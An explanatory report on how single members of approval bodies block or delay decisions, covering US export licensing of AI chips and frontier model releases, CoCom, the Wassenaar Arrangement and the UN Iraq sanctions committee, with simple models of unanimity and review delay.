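# Vetoes and delay in multi-member bodies that approve AI model releases and access to computing power

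## How one member can block or delay an approval

An approval body is a board, committee or set of agencies whose consent an applicant needs before going ahead. Examples include a group of allied governments that clears exports, a committee that grants exceptions to an embargo, and the departments that jointly review a licence. If the body requires unanimity, every member must agree, or at least not object. Each member therefore has a veto, the power to stop a decision that the others support, and can often get much the same result by delaying its answer.

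*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a US rule that takes effect on 19 November 2026. The rule extends licence requirements for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It also extends them to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of remote computing power to Chinese companies. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the US government's request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relayed a report that officials would approve access customer by customer.

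### One chip licence, from filing to decision

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers built around the H200, an AI chip made by Nvidia, to a cloud company in China. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that officials would consider such sales case by case if the applicant met certain security requirements. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, Commerce also required the Departments of State, Defense and Energy to review the applications, which brings the number of agencies involved to four.

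The review period begins when BIS enters the application in its electronic system. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations on processing applications, BIS has nine days to check the paperwork and the product's classification and to send the file to the other three departments at the same time. Each department has ten days to point out missing information and thirty days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. If it sends no such recommendation within the thirty days, the rules treat it as having no objection.

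If all four agree, BIS issues the licence roughly forty days after registration. If they disagree, the case goes to a higher level for decision, with the President as the last resort. On paper, none of the three reviewing departments can block the application alone, but each can send the case up to a level where a chair or a majority decides. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process.

An application can be many months old and still be well within the 90-day limit, because BIS does not count the time an applicant takes to answer questions or accept new conditions. It also does not count the time for most checks on the foreign buyer, for assurances from foreign governments or for notices to Congress.

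### Refusing, holding, keeping silent, asking questions

Where the rules require unanimity, one member can openly block a case by voting against it. This exposes the member more than any other method, because the refusal carries the member's name and, under rules like those of BIS, a legal argument.

A hold is a member's request to suspend a case, which blocks it without a formal refusal. The member does not have to take a final position. It does not even have to return to the case unless the rules set an expiry date for holds. A hold may affect the applicant much as a veto would, though a refused applicant can at least appeal, redesign the deal or sell to somebody else.

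If the rules require an explicit yes from a member, that member can block a case by staying silent. Under a no-objection procedure, such as the thirty-day rule for reviewing departments, a case is approved if nobody objects by the deadline. Silence causes problems when no rule defines what it means. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that US authorities raised no objection when the AI company Anthropic announced the planned release of its model Fable. After the launch, the government made the company take the model offline.

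A request for more information pauses the review deadline, and it is the hardest of these moves to fault because reviewers often need the information. A first request meant to delay the decision looks the same on file as one made in good faith, but a third request about something the first could have covered is stronger evidence of an intent to delay. The ten-day window in the BIS rules seems designed to limit such repeated requests by making each department raise gaps in the file early.

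If no rule fixes a body's membership, an official can also add to the list of those who must agree. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI had shown senior officials its plans for GPT-5.6, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

### Who gains when nothing happens

How much a member gains by blocking or delaying depends on what happens if the body reaches no decision. An exporter without a required licence may not ship, so an undecided application has the same effect as a refused one until the body decides. Opponents of the sale therefore gain from delay without having to win an argument. If the default is approval, supporters gain from delay instead, and objectors must act in time and give reasons.

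BIS applies both defaults in one procedure. If a reviewing department does not respond, its silence counts in the applicant's favour. But once BIS has told an applicant that it intends to deny the licence, the applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final without further notice unless BIS says by the 45th day that it has changed its mind. If an application is still undecided after 90 days, the provision that sets that limit does not make it approved. The default that protects applicants therefore applies to the three outside departments but not to BIS's own delays.

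Delays can also benefit outsiders, such as rival suppliers, who have no seat on the body. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey in which 82% of firms with delayed licences reported that a Chinese or other non-American supplier stood ready to take the order. The council polled its own members, who want faster licences, so the figure is better evidence of what exporters fear than of sales lost. It is still plausible that rival suppliers profit from delays.

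### The arithmetic of needing everyone

Two simple formulas show how the number of members matters. Let q be the chance that any one member objects to a case. If n members object independently of one another, a case passes unanimity with probability

(1 − q)^n

because each member lets it through with probability 1 − q, and independent probabilities multiply. With q at 5%, five members pass 77% of cases and fifteen pass 46%. Every one of the fifteen is happy with 19 cases in 20, yet together they block more than half. For fifteen members to pass 90% of cases, q would have to fall to about 0.7%.

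The formula assumes that all members have the same probability q of objecting, that they decide independently, and that there is a single round with no bargaining. In practice, objections are correlated because members read the same file and often the same intelligence, and some cases worry everybody. Suppose that nine cases in ten are routine, with q at 1%, and the tenth is contentious, with q at 41%. The average is still 5%, but fifteen members now approve 77% of all cases instead of 46%, including about 86% of the routine ones and practically none of the contentious ones. If members always object to the same cases, the body approves 95% however large it is. Rivalry has the opposite effect and leads to more blocked cases. If no two members ever object to the same case, fifteen members block 75%.

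Bargaining can also raise the approval rate. If members drop half of their objections when the applicant returns with a modified proposal, q falls to 2.5% and a fifteen-member body approves 68% of proposals.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used the same multiplication to explain the disappointing results of a federal development programme in Oakland, California, where "numerous approvals and clearances had to be obtained" (from their book, quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*). Taken at face value, their model makes it hard to explain why any federal programme succeeds. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) concluded that the model's result depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case. The same criticism applies to the 5% used here. The formula shows how fast small risks of objection add up, but it is a poor way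 to predict what a particular body will do.

The second formula concerns time. If members review a case in parallel, it waits for the slowest of them. Suppose that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short, a few are very long, and a review that has already lasted a month is no nearer its end than one begun today. If each member takes m days on average, the average wait for all n is

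m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If five members review a file at the same time and each takes 10 days on average, the first review to finish takes an average of 2 days (10 divided by 5). The second takes another 2.5 days (10 divided by 4), and the remaining three add 3.3, 5 and 10 days. The total is about 23 days, compared with 50 if the members review the file one after another. More than two-fifths of the 23 days is spent waiting for the last member alone. The slowest review takes more than 30 days in about 23% of cases, and a thirty-day no-objection rule shortens the wait only in those cases.

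This again assumes that members' delays are independent and equal on average, and that there is no deadline. Departments waiting for the same missing document will be late together, which brings the total closer to one member's 10 days. One permanently overloaded department moves the total further from 10 days, and most of the total is then that department's own delay.

### Veto players

Neither formula includes the members' preferences. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around them. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary for a change of the status quo. His best-known claim is that more veto players make policy harder to change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, derives this claim from the set of alternatives that every veto player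 prefers to the status quo. Adding a player can shrink that set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

Adding a member shrinks the set of acceptable terms only if that member rejects something the others all accept. In an invented example, terms for chip sales run from 0 (free sale) to 10 (a complete ban), a ban is in force, and each agency prefers whatever lies closest to its own ideal. An agency whose ideal is 3 prefers anything short of 10 to the ban, and an agency at 6 prefers anything between 2 and 10, so the two can settle anywhere between 2 and 10. Adding an agency at 4 doesn't change this range, because it accepts everything the other two accept. Tsebelis calls such a member "absorbed". Adding an agency at 9 instead shrinks the range from eight points to two, because it accepts only terms stricter than 8. An agency at 10 would prefer the ban to any other terms, so no agreement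 to change it would be possible.

The number of members can therefore be a poor guide to how hard approval is to get. Under the first formula, every extra member lowers the odds of approval, but on Tsebelis's account, a member whose views lie between those of existing members adds no obstacle. The distance between the members with the most extreme views matters more than the number of members between them.

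Tsebelis uses the European Union as a real example. Its Council of Ministers normally required unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This fits the theory, but governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably already wanted the single market, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the new voting rule and how much from their support for the market.

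Tsebelis wrote about legislation, where a new policy stays in place until someone changes it, so his theory needs some care when applied to licences. An approval body decides each application separately, and the status quo is the default outcome if its members don't agree. If the default is refusal, adding veto players with distant views should lead to more refusals and longer bargaining. Tsebelis points out that anyone who likes the status quo should welcome this stability, and *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view that systems with more veto players keep commitments better but adapt less well. For example, requiring several departments to agree before an embargo is changed prevents any one of them from bargaining it away, but also makes the embargo hard to update when a banned chip becomes obsolete.

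### Delay, capture and politicisation in the record

Delay is the time a complete application remains undecided past the deadline in the body's rules or, if the rules set no deadline, past the time comparable cases take. Dates are enough to measure delay but not to identify its cause, which may be something other than a veto.

When one member vetoes or holds a case, the file shows that the other members have finished and that member has not, or that it keeps adding conditions. A staff shortage slows all work, including cases that involve no dispute. BIS, for instance, must answer requests to classify a product within 14 days and does not have to refer them to other departments, so a backlog there suggests a staff shortage more than a dispute between agencies. When policy is unsettled, a whole category of cases stops at the same time and resumes when the rule is issued.

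The H200 sales show how a delay can have several causes at once. In February 2026, Asia Financial reported that Commerce had completed its analysis while State was pressing for tougher restrictions, and that Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew the terms. The account comes from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If the account is right, State appeared to be holding up the approvals. But BIS had changed its policy only the month before, so by arguing over conditions in the first cases, State may also have been helping to settle what the new rule meant. Beijing was also attaching restrictive conditions, so a quicker answer from State would not necessarily have led to sales.

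Policy on model releases is even less settled. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* describes a voluntary framework created by executive order in June 2026. Under it, developers offer the government certain frontier models (those at or near the highest capability available) for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases, according to a July report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the administration had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models were covered. A developer left waiting under those conditions cannot show that anybody is blocking it, because it has no deadline or list of members to point to.

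Capture is the use of a body's powers to serve the private or commercial interests of a member or of those the body regulates. It is easier to see across many cases than in one. For example, holds may fall mainly on one company's competitors, or lift once a member's own firms win the contract. Such patterns may have an innocent explanation, such as the competitors having riskier customers, so a fair test compares cases with similar goods and similar buyers.

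Politicisation means deciding cases by political aims unrelated to the body's stated criteria. The signs are similar cases decided differently, reasons that cite none of the criteria, and a refusal withdrawn after a bargain on another subject. The duty to cite a legal basis for each recommended denial helps expose politicisation, because reviewers can check the stated basis. Broad criteria make this check weaker, since few political aims fall clearly outside the remit of a body that may refuse on grounds of "foreign policy".

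GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Commerce Department sent 83% of its licence applications to other agencies in fiscal year 2000. Those applications took 54 days on average to reach a final decision, against 28 days for the rest. Some of the extra 26 days was surely spent waiting for other departments, but the gap probably overstates the delay caused by consultation. Applications that need outside review are likely to involve more sensitive goods and buyers, and would probably have taken longer even if a single agency had decided them.

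## CoCom: unanimous consent for exports to the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which every government could veto the others' exports. CoCom kept common lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell to communist countries. Its delegates met every week in Paris to consider requests for exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) and *Export Controls* (GAO, 1979), both reports to the US Congress, describe how they handled those requests.

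### An embargo without a treaty

The founding governments agreed on CoCom's framework in November 1949, probably without putting anything in writing. The committee started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. No treaty bound the members, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gives this as the reason for the unanimity rule, since a majority could not bind a government that disagreed.

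At first the United States had strong leverage because the Battle Act of 1951 let it cut off aid to any country that exported embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never did, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than American aid.

CoCom had a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines. The strictest part of that list, List I, contained goods that members could sell to communist countries only if the committee granted an exception. By one estimate, the embargo covered 285 items in January 1952, 170 in August 1954, after the Korean War, and 149 in 1976.

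Members had to agree unanimously to add an item to the list or remove one. An item stayed on the list if any member objected to its removal, so the rule favoured whichever government wanted the strictest controls, usually the United States. In the 1980s, a US National Academies panel accepted in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that additions should need everyone's agreement, but called unanimity an unnecessary obstacle to removals. If one member blocked a removal, the others could end up formally supporting a control they no longer believed in and enforcing it laxly.

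The allies complained about the unanimity rule, but some of their officials supported keeping it. In 1990 British officials told another panel that only consensus kept competition between exporters fair, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991). A French official also supported consensus, though he did not see how CoCom could really change if one country could block sixteen others.

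CoCom's declassified record *The Review of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959) shows how members drafted rules under this system. On 23 July 1959, nine delegations discussed a single paragraph of the exceptions procedure. The British delegate rejected the draft and offered new wording. Four other delegates found it acceptable, and the Japanese delegate accepted it subject to his government's approval. The American delegate could not tell whether the changes were substantive and questioned the need for them. The chairman then combined sentences from the two versions. Eight delegations accepted his compromise, the American delegate accepted it subject to approval from Washington, and the committee postponed the discussion for four days. Such a conditional acceptance has much the same effect as a hold.

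### One computer, from Washington to Paris

In 1977, an American company that wanted to sell a List I computer to a civilian buyer in Moscow first had to pass a review by interagency committees in Washington, which the State Department chaired. Officials from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, advised by the CIA, considered the machine's technical specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether the Soviet Union could get an equivalent from a country outside CoCom. If the officials disagreed, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. State did not send a recommendation to Paris, where CoCom's members also had to agree unanimously, until Defense and the other agencies concerned agreed.

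The US delegation then submitted the request to CoCom, and the other fourteen governments reviewed it. A decision was due 18 days after submission. If the members were not ready, the case automatically came back two weeks later, on day 32, and after that the requesting government could keep it open by extending it a week at a time. A delegate who was not ready to agree or object could "reserve" his government's opinion, which was CoCom's version of a hold. Another member's silence did not count as consent when a deadline passed. If all the members agreed, CoCom advised the US government that the sale could go ahead.

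A presidential task force's draft report, cited by OTA, found that CoCom approval added an average of 40 days to most US export cases. That is about equal to the original 18 days plus the two-week extension and one more week.

US law still applied to American parts after they had left the country, so a French company selling a computer that contained them needed a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department as well as CoCom's approval. No other member required such licences. The United States could therefore block the sale either at CoCom in Paris, where it had to state its position to its allies, or by refusing the licence in Washington.

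### Few refusals, many unfinished cases

OTA reproduces counts of what happened to exception requests from 1974 to 1977. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Refusal rate | Pending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
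| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 2.9% | 16.2% |

Another table in the same report gives 886 approvals for 1977 instead of 836. The lower figure is probably correct, because the columns add up to 1,087 only with 836. Using 886 would change the refusal rate only slightly, to 2.7%.

In 1977, a request was more than five times as likely to be pending as refused. In a steady queue, dividing the number of pending requests by the number arriving each day gives a rough estimate of the average wait. If the pending counts are typical of the whole year, the average wait rose from about 29 days in 1974 to 59 in 1977, more than three times the 18-day target.

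Counting requests rather than their value also makes the committee look more permissive than it was with large deals. The 36 requests that governments withdrew in 1976 were 3.4% of the total, but they were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of exports that CoCom approved that year. One or two large contracts may explain this, since withdrawals in 1977 were worth only $9 million. Still, a government that expects a veto can withdraw its request, and the case is then not counted as a refusal.

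The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Under the simple model in which every member is equally likely to object, CoCom's 96% approval rate that year would mean that each member objected to roughly one request in 400, but the United States objected to about 6% of the foreign requests that the committee decided. Other governments may have joined some of those objections, but they blocked only one request without American support. For most exporters, then, the outcome depended on the US government's view, and adding a sixteenth member with views like those of France or West Germany would probably have made little difference.

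### Commercial rivalry or a slow review?

Many allies suspected that Washington used its veto to protect American companies. French officials told OTA that a country without a particular technology would object to another member's exports until it had developed its own version. They also complained that Washington could delay French sales through re-export licences while American companies exported through their European subsidiaries.

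A West German reactor sale added to these suspicions. Kraftwerkunion planned to build a $600 million nuclear power plant in Soviet Kaliningrad. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom, citing the lack of international inspections. The American company Westinghouse, which competed with Kraftwerkunion elsewhere, was reportedly interested in the same contract. West Germany abandoned the project in March 1976, officially because of a dispute over electricity supplies to West Berlin. German officials and businessmen later disagreed about whether CoCom had approved the sale. The commercial explanation has a weakness, because a CoCom refusal would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.

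CoCom refused 101 requests between 1974 and 1977, none of them American, although the United States submitted about two-fifths of all requests. These counts seem to support the allies, but the same pattern would appear if the United States was simply stricter than they were, whatever its motives. US officials could reject weak American applications before they reached CoCom in Paris, and the allied governments rarely objected to any request that did.

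GAO's audit examined 76 requests from members other than the United States that were decided or withdrawn in the second half of 1977. The sample included all 12 rejections, all 16 withdrawals, 6 approvals of requests from before 1977, and a random fifth of the other approvals (42). For 48 of the 76 requests, the exporter needed no US re-export licence. The United States missed the scheduled decision date in at least 25 of those 48, while all the other members together reserved their opinions in five. Where GAO had records, the United States reserved its opinion for 36 days on average, compared with about one day for the slowest other member.

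The 36-day figure overstates the typical American delay because the sample included every failed request but only a fifth of the ordinary approvals. Counting each of those approvals five times reduces the American delay to about 17 days. The same correction gives an average of 54 days from start to finish across all requests, close to the queue estimate of 59 days for 1977.

Re-export licences seem to have added the most delay in difficult cases. Requests that needed one took 189 days on average, compared with 57 for the others. For requests that members both submitted and approved in 1977, the averages were only 37 and 29 days, partly because any request in that group must have taken less than a year.

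Much of GAO's evidence points to a slow review in Washington:

- In the first half of 1977 the United States decided only 41 of 202 requests by their first discussion date, and another 31 within the two-week extension.
- Some American export control officials did not know that CoCom had deadlines.
- In a trial, the US delegation in Paris recommended an answer to each request before the agencies in Washington had finished. Its recommendation matched their final position in 25 of 27 cases.

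The trial suggests that Washington could have let its delegate approve many routine requests without changing the result. The State Department proposed this, but the agencies were still studying what counted as a routine request when GAO issued its report. Most other countries' delegates already had the authority to decide.

American exporters also had to wait, with 13% of their requests pending in 1977, compared with 18% of foreign ones. If the United States had wanted to give its companies a head start, it would probably have cleared their requests much faster. The allies also caused some of the delay. In five cases that the United States held for more than 90 days, American officials said the original request lacked necessary data, and the other governments took between 85 and 266 days to supply it. Some US officials suspected that their allies were leaving the United States to do the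 detailed checks and take the blame for unwelcome answers.

The National Academies panel looked for evidence that the United States had used the exceptions process for unfair commercial advantage, especially on its visits to Europe and Asia, and found none. It did find that smaller governments often relied on industry advisers to assess other countries' requests. This led to suspicions that the advisers' companies were learning about their competitors' business, which could happen even if nobody blocked a sale.

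A slow review therefore explains the routine delays better than commercial rivalry does. It doesn't explain the refusals, which fit the stricter American view of what was militarily useful. Rivalry could still have influenced individual decisions, but the totals from OTA and GAO can't be used to test this because they don't separate American objections to products that US companies also sold from objections to products that they didn't sell.

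### Ways around a veto

Under CoCom's rules, a government could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with an export that the committee had rejected. OTA cites a State Department official who said members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. Governments far more often kept difficult cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it raised the matter directly with other governments at a high political level.

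The United States also bypassed CoCom when that suited it. In 1962 it wanted to stop sales of steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline but expected Britain to refuse an embargo in CoCom, so it obtained one through NATO instead. West Germany cancelled its contracts under American pressure. Britain ignored the embargo, Italy and Japan also sold pipe, and the Soviet Union completed the line about a year late.

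A member could also change the policy by no longer following it, since a veto could keep the common rule in place but could not make other governments comply. In 1957 one government relaxed its controls on trade with China, which had been stricter than those on trade with the Soviet Union. According to GAO, the others followed because they believed they had no alternative.

Members could export some of the less sensitive, lower-performance items on the lists by notifying CoCom, without asking for an exception. This trade was worth about $100 million a year, compared with about $200 million through exception requests. The arrangement spared the committee many decisions, but even the major members' notifications were 18 months overdue on average, and the US government gave them only a cursory look.

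After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for exports of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. This ended the delay because refusal was now certain. It probably also blocked more harmless sales, since CoCom had previously approved nearly all the requests it decided, and many of those sales must have seemed harmless to every member. Members continued to request exceptions for other countries. China became the main destination in American requests, and in 1985 the members approved a faster procedure for exports there.

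### Wassenaar: common lists, national licences

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two years later, they and several other countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Russia is a member, and Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, describes the arrangement as open to almost any state, with members whose security interests conflict. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, explains that CoCom tried to deny "strategic goods" to communist countries, whereas Wassenaar tries to prevent build-ups of arms that could destabilise a region.

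Wassenaar's members must reach consensus to change the common control lists, but each government decides its own export licences. If a German company wants to sell a listed laser abroad, Germany can approve the sale without permission from Russia or America.

Whereas an objection to a CoCom exception request stopped the sale, an objection to a new entry on Wassenaar's common list leaves the product off the list, so exporters can keep selling it unless their own governments restrict it. This default favours exporters and buyers over governments that want new controls.

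The power to block additions to the control list matters most for new technologies, which no member has agreed to control yet. CoCom members had this power, but they broadly agreed on who the adversary was. The Wassenaar Arrangement gives the same power to a country whose access to chips and quantum computers many other members want to limit.

### Russia's veto and the parallel lists

The chair's annual statements list what Wassenaar's members agreed, so evidence of blocked proposals has to come from elsewhere. In January 2024 the European Commission cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. In a later memorandum on the EU's 2025 control list, the Commission itself said that international export control bodies had made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour following its war of aggression against Ukraine (European Commission,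 2025). The Commission is hardly neutral, but SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, also says that a Russian veto prevented Wassenaar from agreeing on several additions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites that year, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes progress at Wassenaar as "effectively stalled" since 2022, which is too strong for the lists as a whole. Russia had little reason to block changes that loosened controls or clarified their wording, but new controls on advanced chips would have made it harder for Russia to buy them.

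Other governments responded by writing their own controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU countries that adopted national lists for emerging technologies. These lists can differ in wording and coverage, so a product that needs a licence in one country may not need one in another. EU law partly addresses this by allowing a member state to require licences for items on another's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a compilation of the lists in July 2026 to make this easier.

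A common EU list was harder to arrange. Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the Commission may amend the list only in line with commitments that EU countries have accepted under treaties or as members of bodies such as Wassenaar. Russia's veto seemed to extend to EU law, because a proposal it blocked produced no Wassenaar commitment. The member states got around this on 23 May 2025 by telling the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" (European Commission, *EU list of dual use items*, 2025).

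The EU had in effect replaced a consensus of 42 countries with a consensus of 27 whose views were much closer. On Tsebelis's account, this should make agreement easier. In the final stage, the Commission's update takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within two months. Either can extend that period by two more months.

The 2025 update took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the member states confirmed their commitments but more than three and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It added a "500 series" of controls that are not on the Wassenaar lists, including some on quantum computers and very powerful chips. Britain adopted similar controls from 16 December 2025.

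The EU repeated the method in 2026. Member states notified the Commission of more commitments on 15 April, and the resulting list applies from 20 November, according to The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The 2025 controls covered chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. The new list also covers data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a performance of 4,000 therefore needs a licence if that area is 600 square millimetres (a ratio of about 6.7), but this entry doesn't cover it if the area is 700 (about 5.7).

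The update also adds chipmaking equipment to the list, including tools for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine circuit patterns. It slightly loosens the controls on quantum computers. The machines stay on the list, but a general entry no longer covers the technology for developing, making or using them. More specific controls on quantum components remain.

The same EU list includes changes that Wassenaar and similar bodies did agree on, many of which relax controls on industrial goods. For one common class of industrial laser, the power above which exporters need a licence rises from 1 to 2 kilowatts. So Wassenaar still updates common standards for ordinary industrial goods, while the EU handles the most contested chip and quantum controls outside it.

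More countries can adopt parallel controls without Russia's consent. Norway, which is outside the EU, bases its control list on the EU's, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) says Norway is likely to adopt the latest additions. But each government has to choose to join, and suppliers in countries that do not join can still sell to buyers the others refuse.

WorldECR (2024) relayed an analysis of American and European government discussions about avoiding Russia's veto through a "Wassenaar minus one", either by excluding Russia or by continuing without it. Since Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia could presumably block its own exclusion. It was still one of the 42 participating states in December 2025, and the next annual meeting is due in December 2026.

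## The UN Iraq sanctions committee: holds on humanitarian contracts

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned most trade with Iraq and created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions. Contracts to supply Iraqi civilians with billions of dollars' worth of food, medicine and equipment later needed the approval of this "661 Committee", and any one member could stop a contract.

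Contracts worth billions of dollars were still held up in the 661 Committee, even though it counted silence as consent, whereas CoCom made exporters wait until every government had agreed. The fullest account comes from an inquiry that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2004 after allegations of corruption, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) drew on records of the committee's 247 formal meetings, notes from about 62 informal ones, and interviews with officials.

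### The path of a contract

The committee adopted its consensus rule at its second meeting, and the minutes record no reason for it. The Security Council can act with nine votes as long as none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) votes against. Consensus gave the ten elected members a veto on the committee too, but the permanent members still dominated it. When members disagreed, the chairman could consult them but could not decide the matter, and one chairman called his role "most miserable".

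At first the committee mainly handled donations and other exceptions to the embargo. Its work changed in December 1996, when the Oil-for-Food Programme began allowing Iraq to sell oil again. Buyers had to pay into an account controlled by the UN, which released money for approved purposes. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil this way before the programme ended in 2003.

Iraq chose its own suppliers. If it wanted to buy water pumps, for example, the contract went through these steps:

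1. The supplier's government submitted the contract through its mission to the UN.
2. Customs experts at the Office of the Iraq Programme (OIP), the UN office that ran the programme from 1997, checked the price, whether the goods were on the list of planned purchases, and whether there was money to pay for them.
3. OIP sent the committee a report. Members had two days to object to food or medical supplies and seven days to object to other goods. If nobody objected, the contract was approved.
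4. The UN's bank issued a letter of credit, inspectors checked the goods when they entered Iraq, and the bank paid the supplier.

During the third step, a member could block the contract or place a hold on it. The two-day and seven-day deadlines limited how long members had to object, but not how long a hold could last. In October 2001, OIP had a list of applications for which it had waited more than 75 days for a reply from the government that had placed the hold. The no-objection procedure therefore protected suppliers only against members who did not respond to an application. Once a member had placed a hold, the contract stayed on hold if that member did nothing further.

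### Who placed the holds, and why

American and British officials estimated that the United States placed about 90% of the holds and Britain about 10%. Other members occasionally placed one, while Dutch, Norwegian and Syrian officials said their countries never had. As at CoCom, the views of the strictest member mattered much more than the number of members with a veto.

The US mission in New York sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies reviewed it. They mainly worried that Iraq might use civilian goods to rebuild its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Many holds were requests for missing technical specifications, which could be seriously important for security. A reviewer who does not know what a pump is made of, for example, may be unable to tell whether it could handle corrosive chemicals as well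 as water. The United States also placed holds on contracts with suspected Iraqi front companies, and sometimes it placed holds because it needed more time to read long documents.

One US official acknowledged that Washington defined dual-use goods more broadly than other members did. A Dutch official thought the suspicions were exaggerated and that the United States was using holds to try to change Iraq's government, which would be politicisation. A Portuguese official considered the holds restrictive but not arbitrary, and pointed out that only the United States and Britain had the staff to screen the contracts.

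The difference in staff probably explains part of the 90% figure. Many members relied on the Americans and British to find dangerous goods, so those two governments placed the holds and took the criticism. But Germany and Japan also reviewed contracts closely while on the committee, and they placed almost none of the holds. They served only short terms, but their record suggests that the United States was stricter as well as more thorough.

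Iraq accused both governments of obstruction. The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001) complained that the United States had held two contracts for insecticides as dual-use goods, though the committee had approved similar contracts for the same insecticides two phases earlier (a phase lasted about six months). The letter also alleged that the United States held another contract on the grounds that its goods were on a UN list of dual-use items, even though the committee's own experts had said they were not on the list.

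Iraq argued that this inconsistency proved an intention to harm its people. Different decisions on similar goods are one sign of politicisation, but they could also have come from new intelligence, a different buyer or supplier, or different reviewers in Washington. The second complaint is harder to answer if Iraq described the case correctly, because experts could check the stated reason for the hold. But Iraq had an obvious interest in the dispute and picked its own examples.

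Britain seems to have been more cautious about placing holds. Its officials said they weighed the risk of weapons programmes against the effect on Iraqi civilians. In an April 2001 letter to OIP, Britain discussed fifteen contracts with suspicious payment terms. It had not held most of them, for humanitarian reasons, and had lifted its few holds after about a day.

### From $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion

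By August 2000, contracts worth $1.7 billion were on hold, according to Reuters' *U.N. official wants new approach to Iraq programme*. Benon Sevan, head of the UN's Office of the Iraq Programme, said these were about 10% of the contracts processed, but 21% of those for the oil industry. By 11 May, almost certainly in 2001, the total on hold had reached about $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

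The total more than doubled in nine months. The Security Council had removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales in December 1999, so Iraq had the money to submit more contracts. It was also buying more infrastructure equipment, which was more likely than food to have a military use. These changes could have raised the total even if reviewers had become no stricter.

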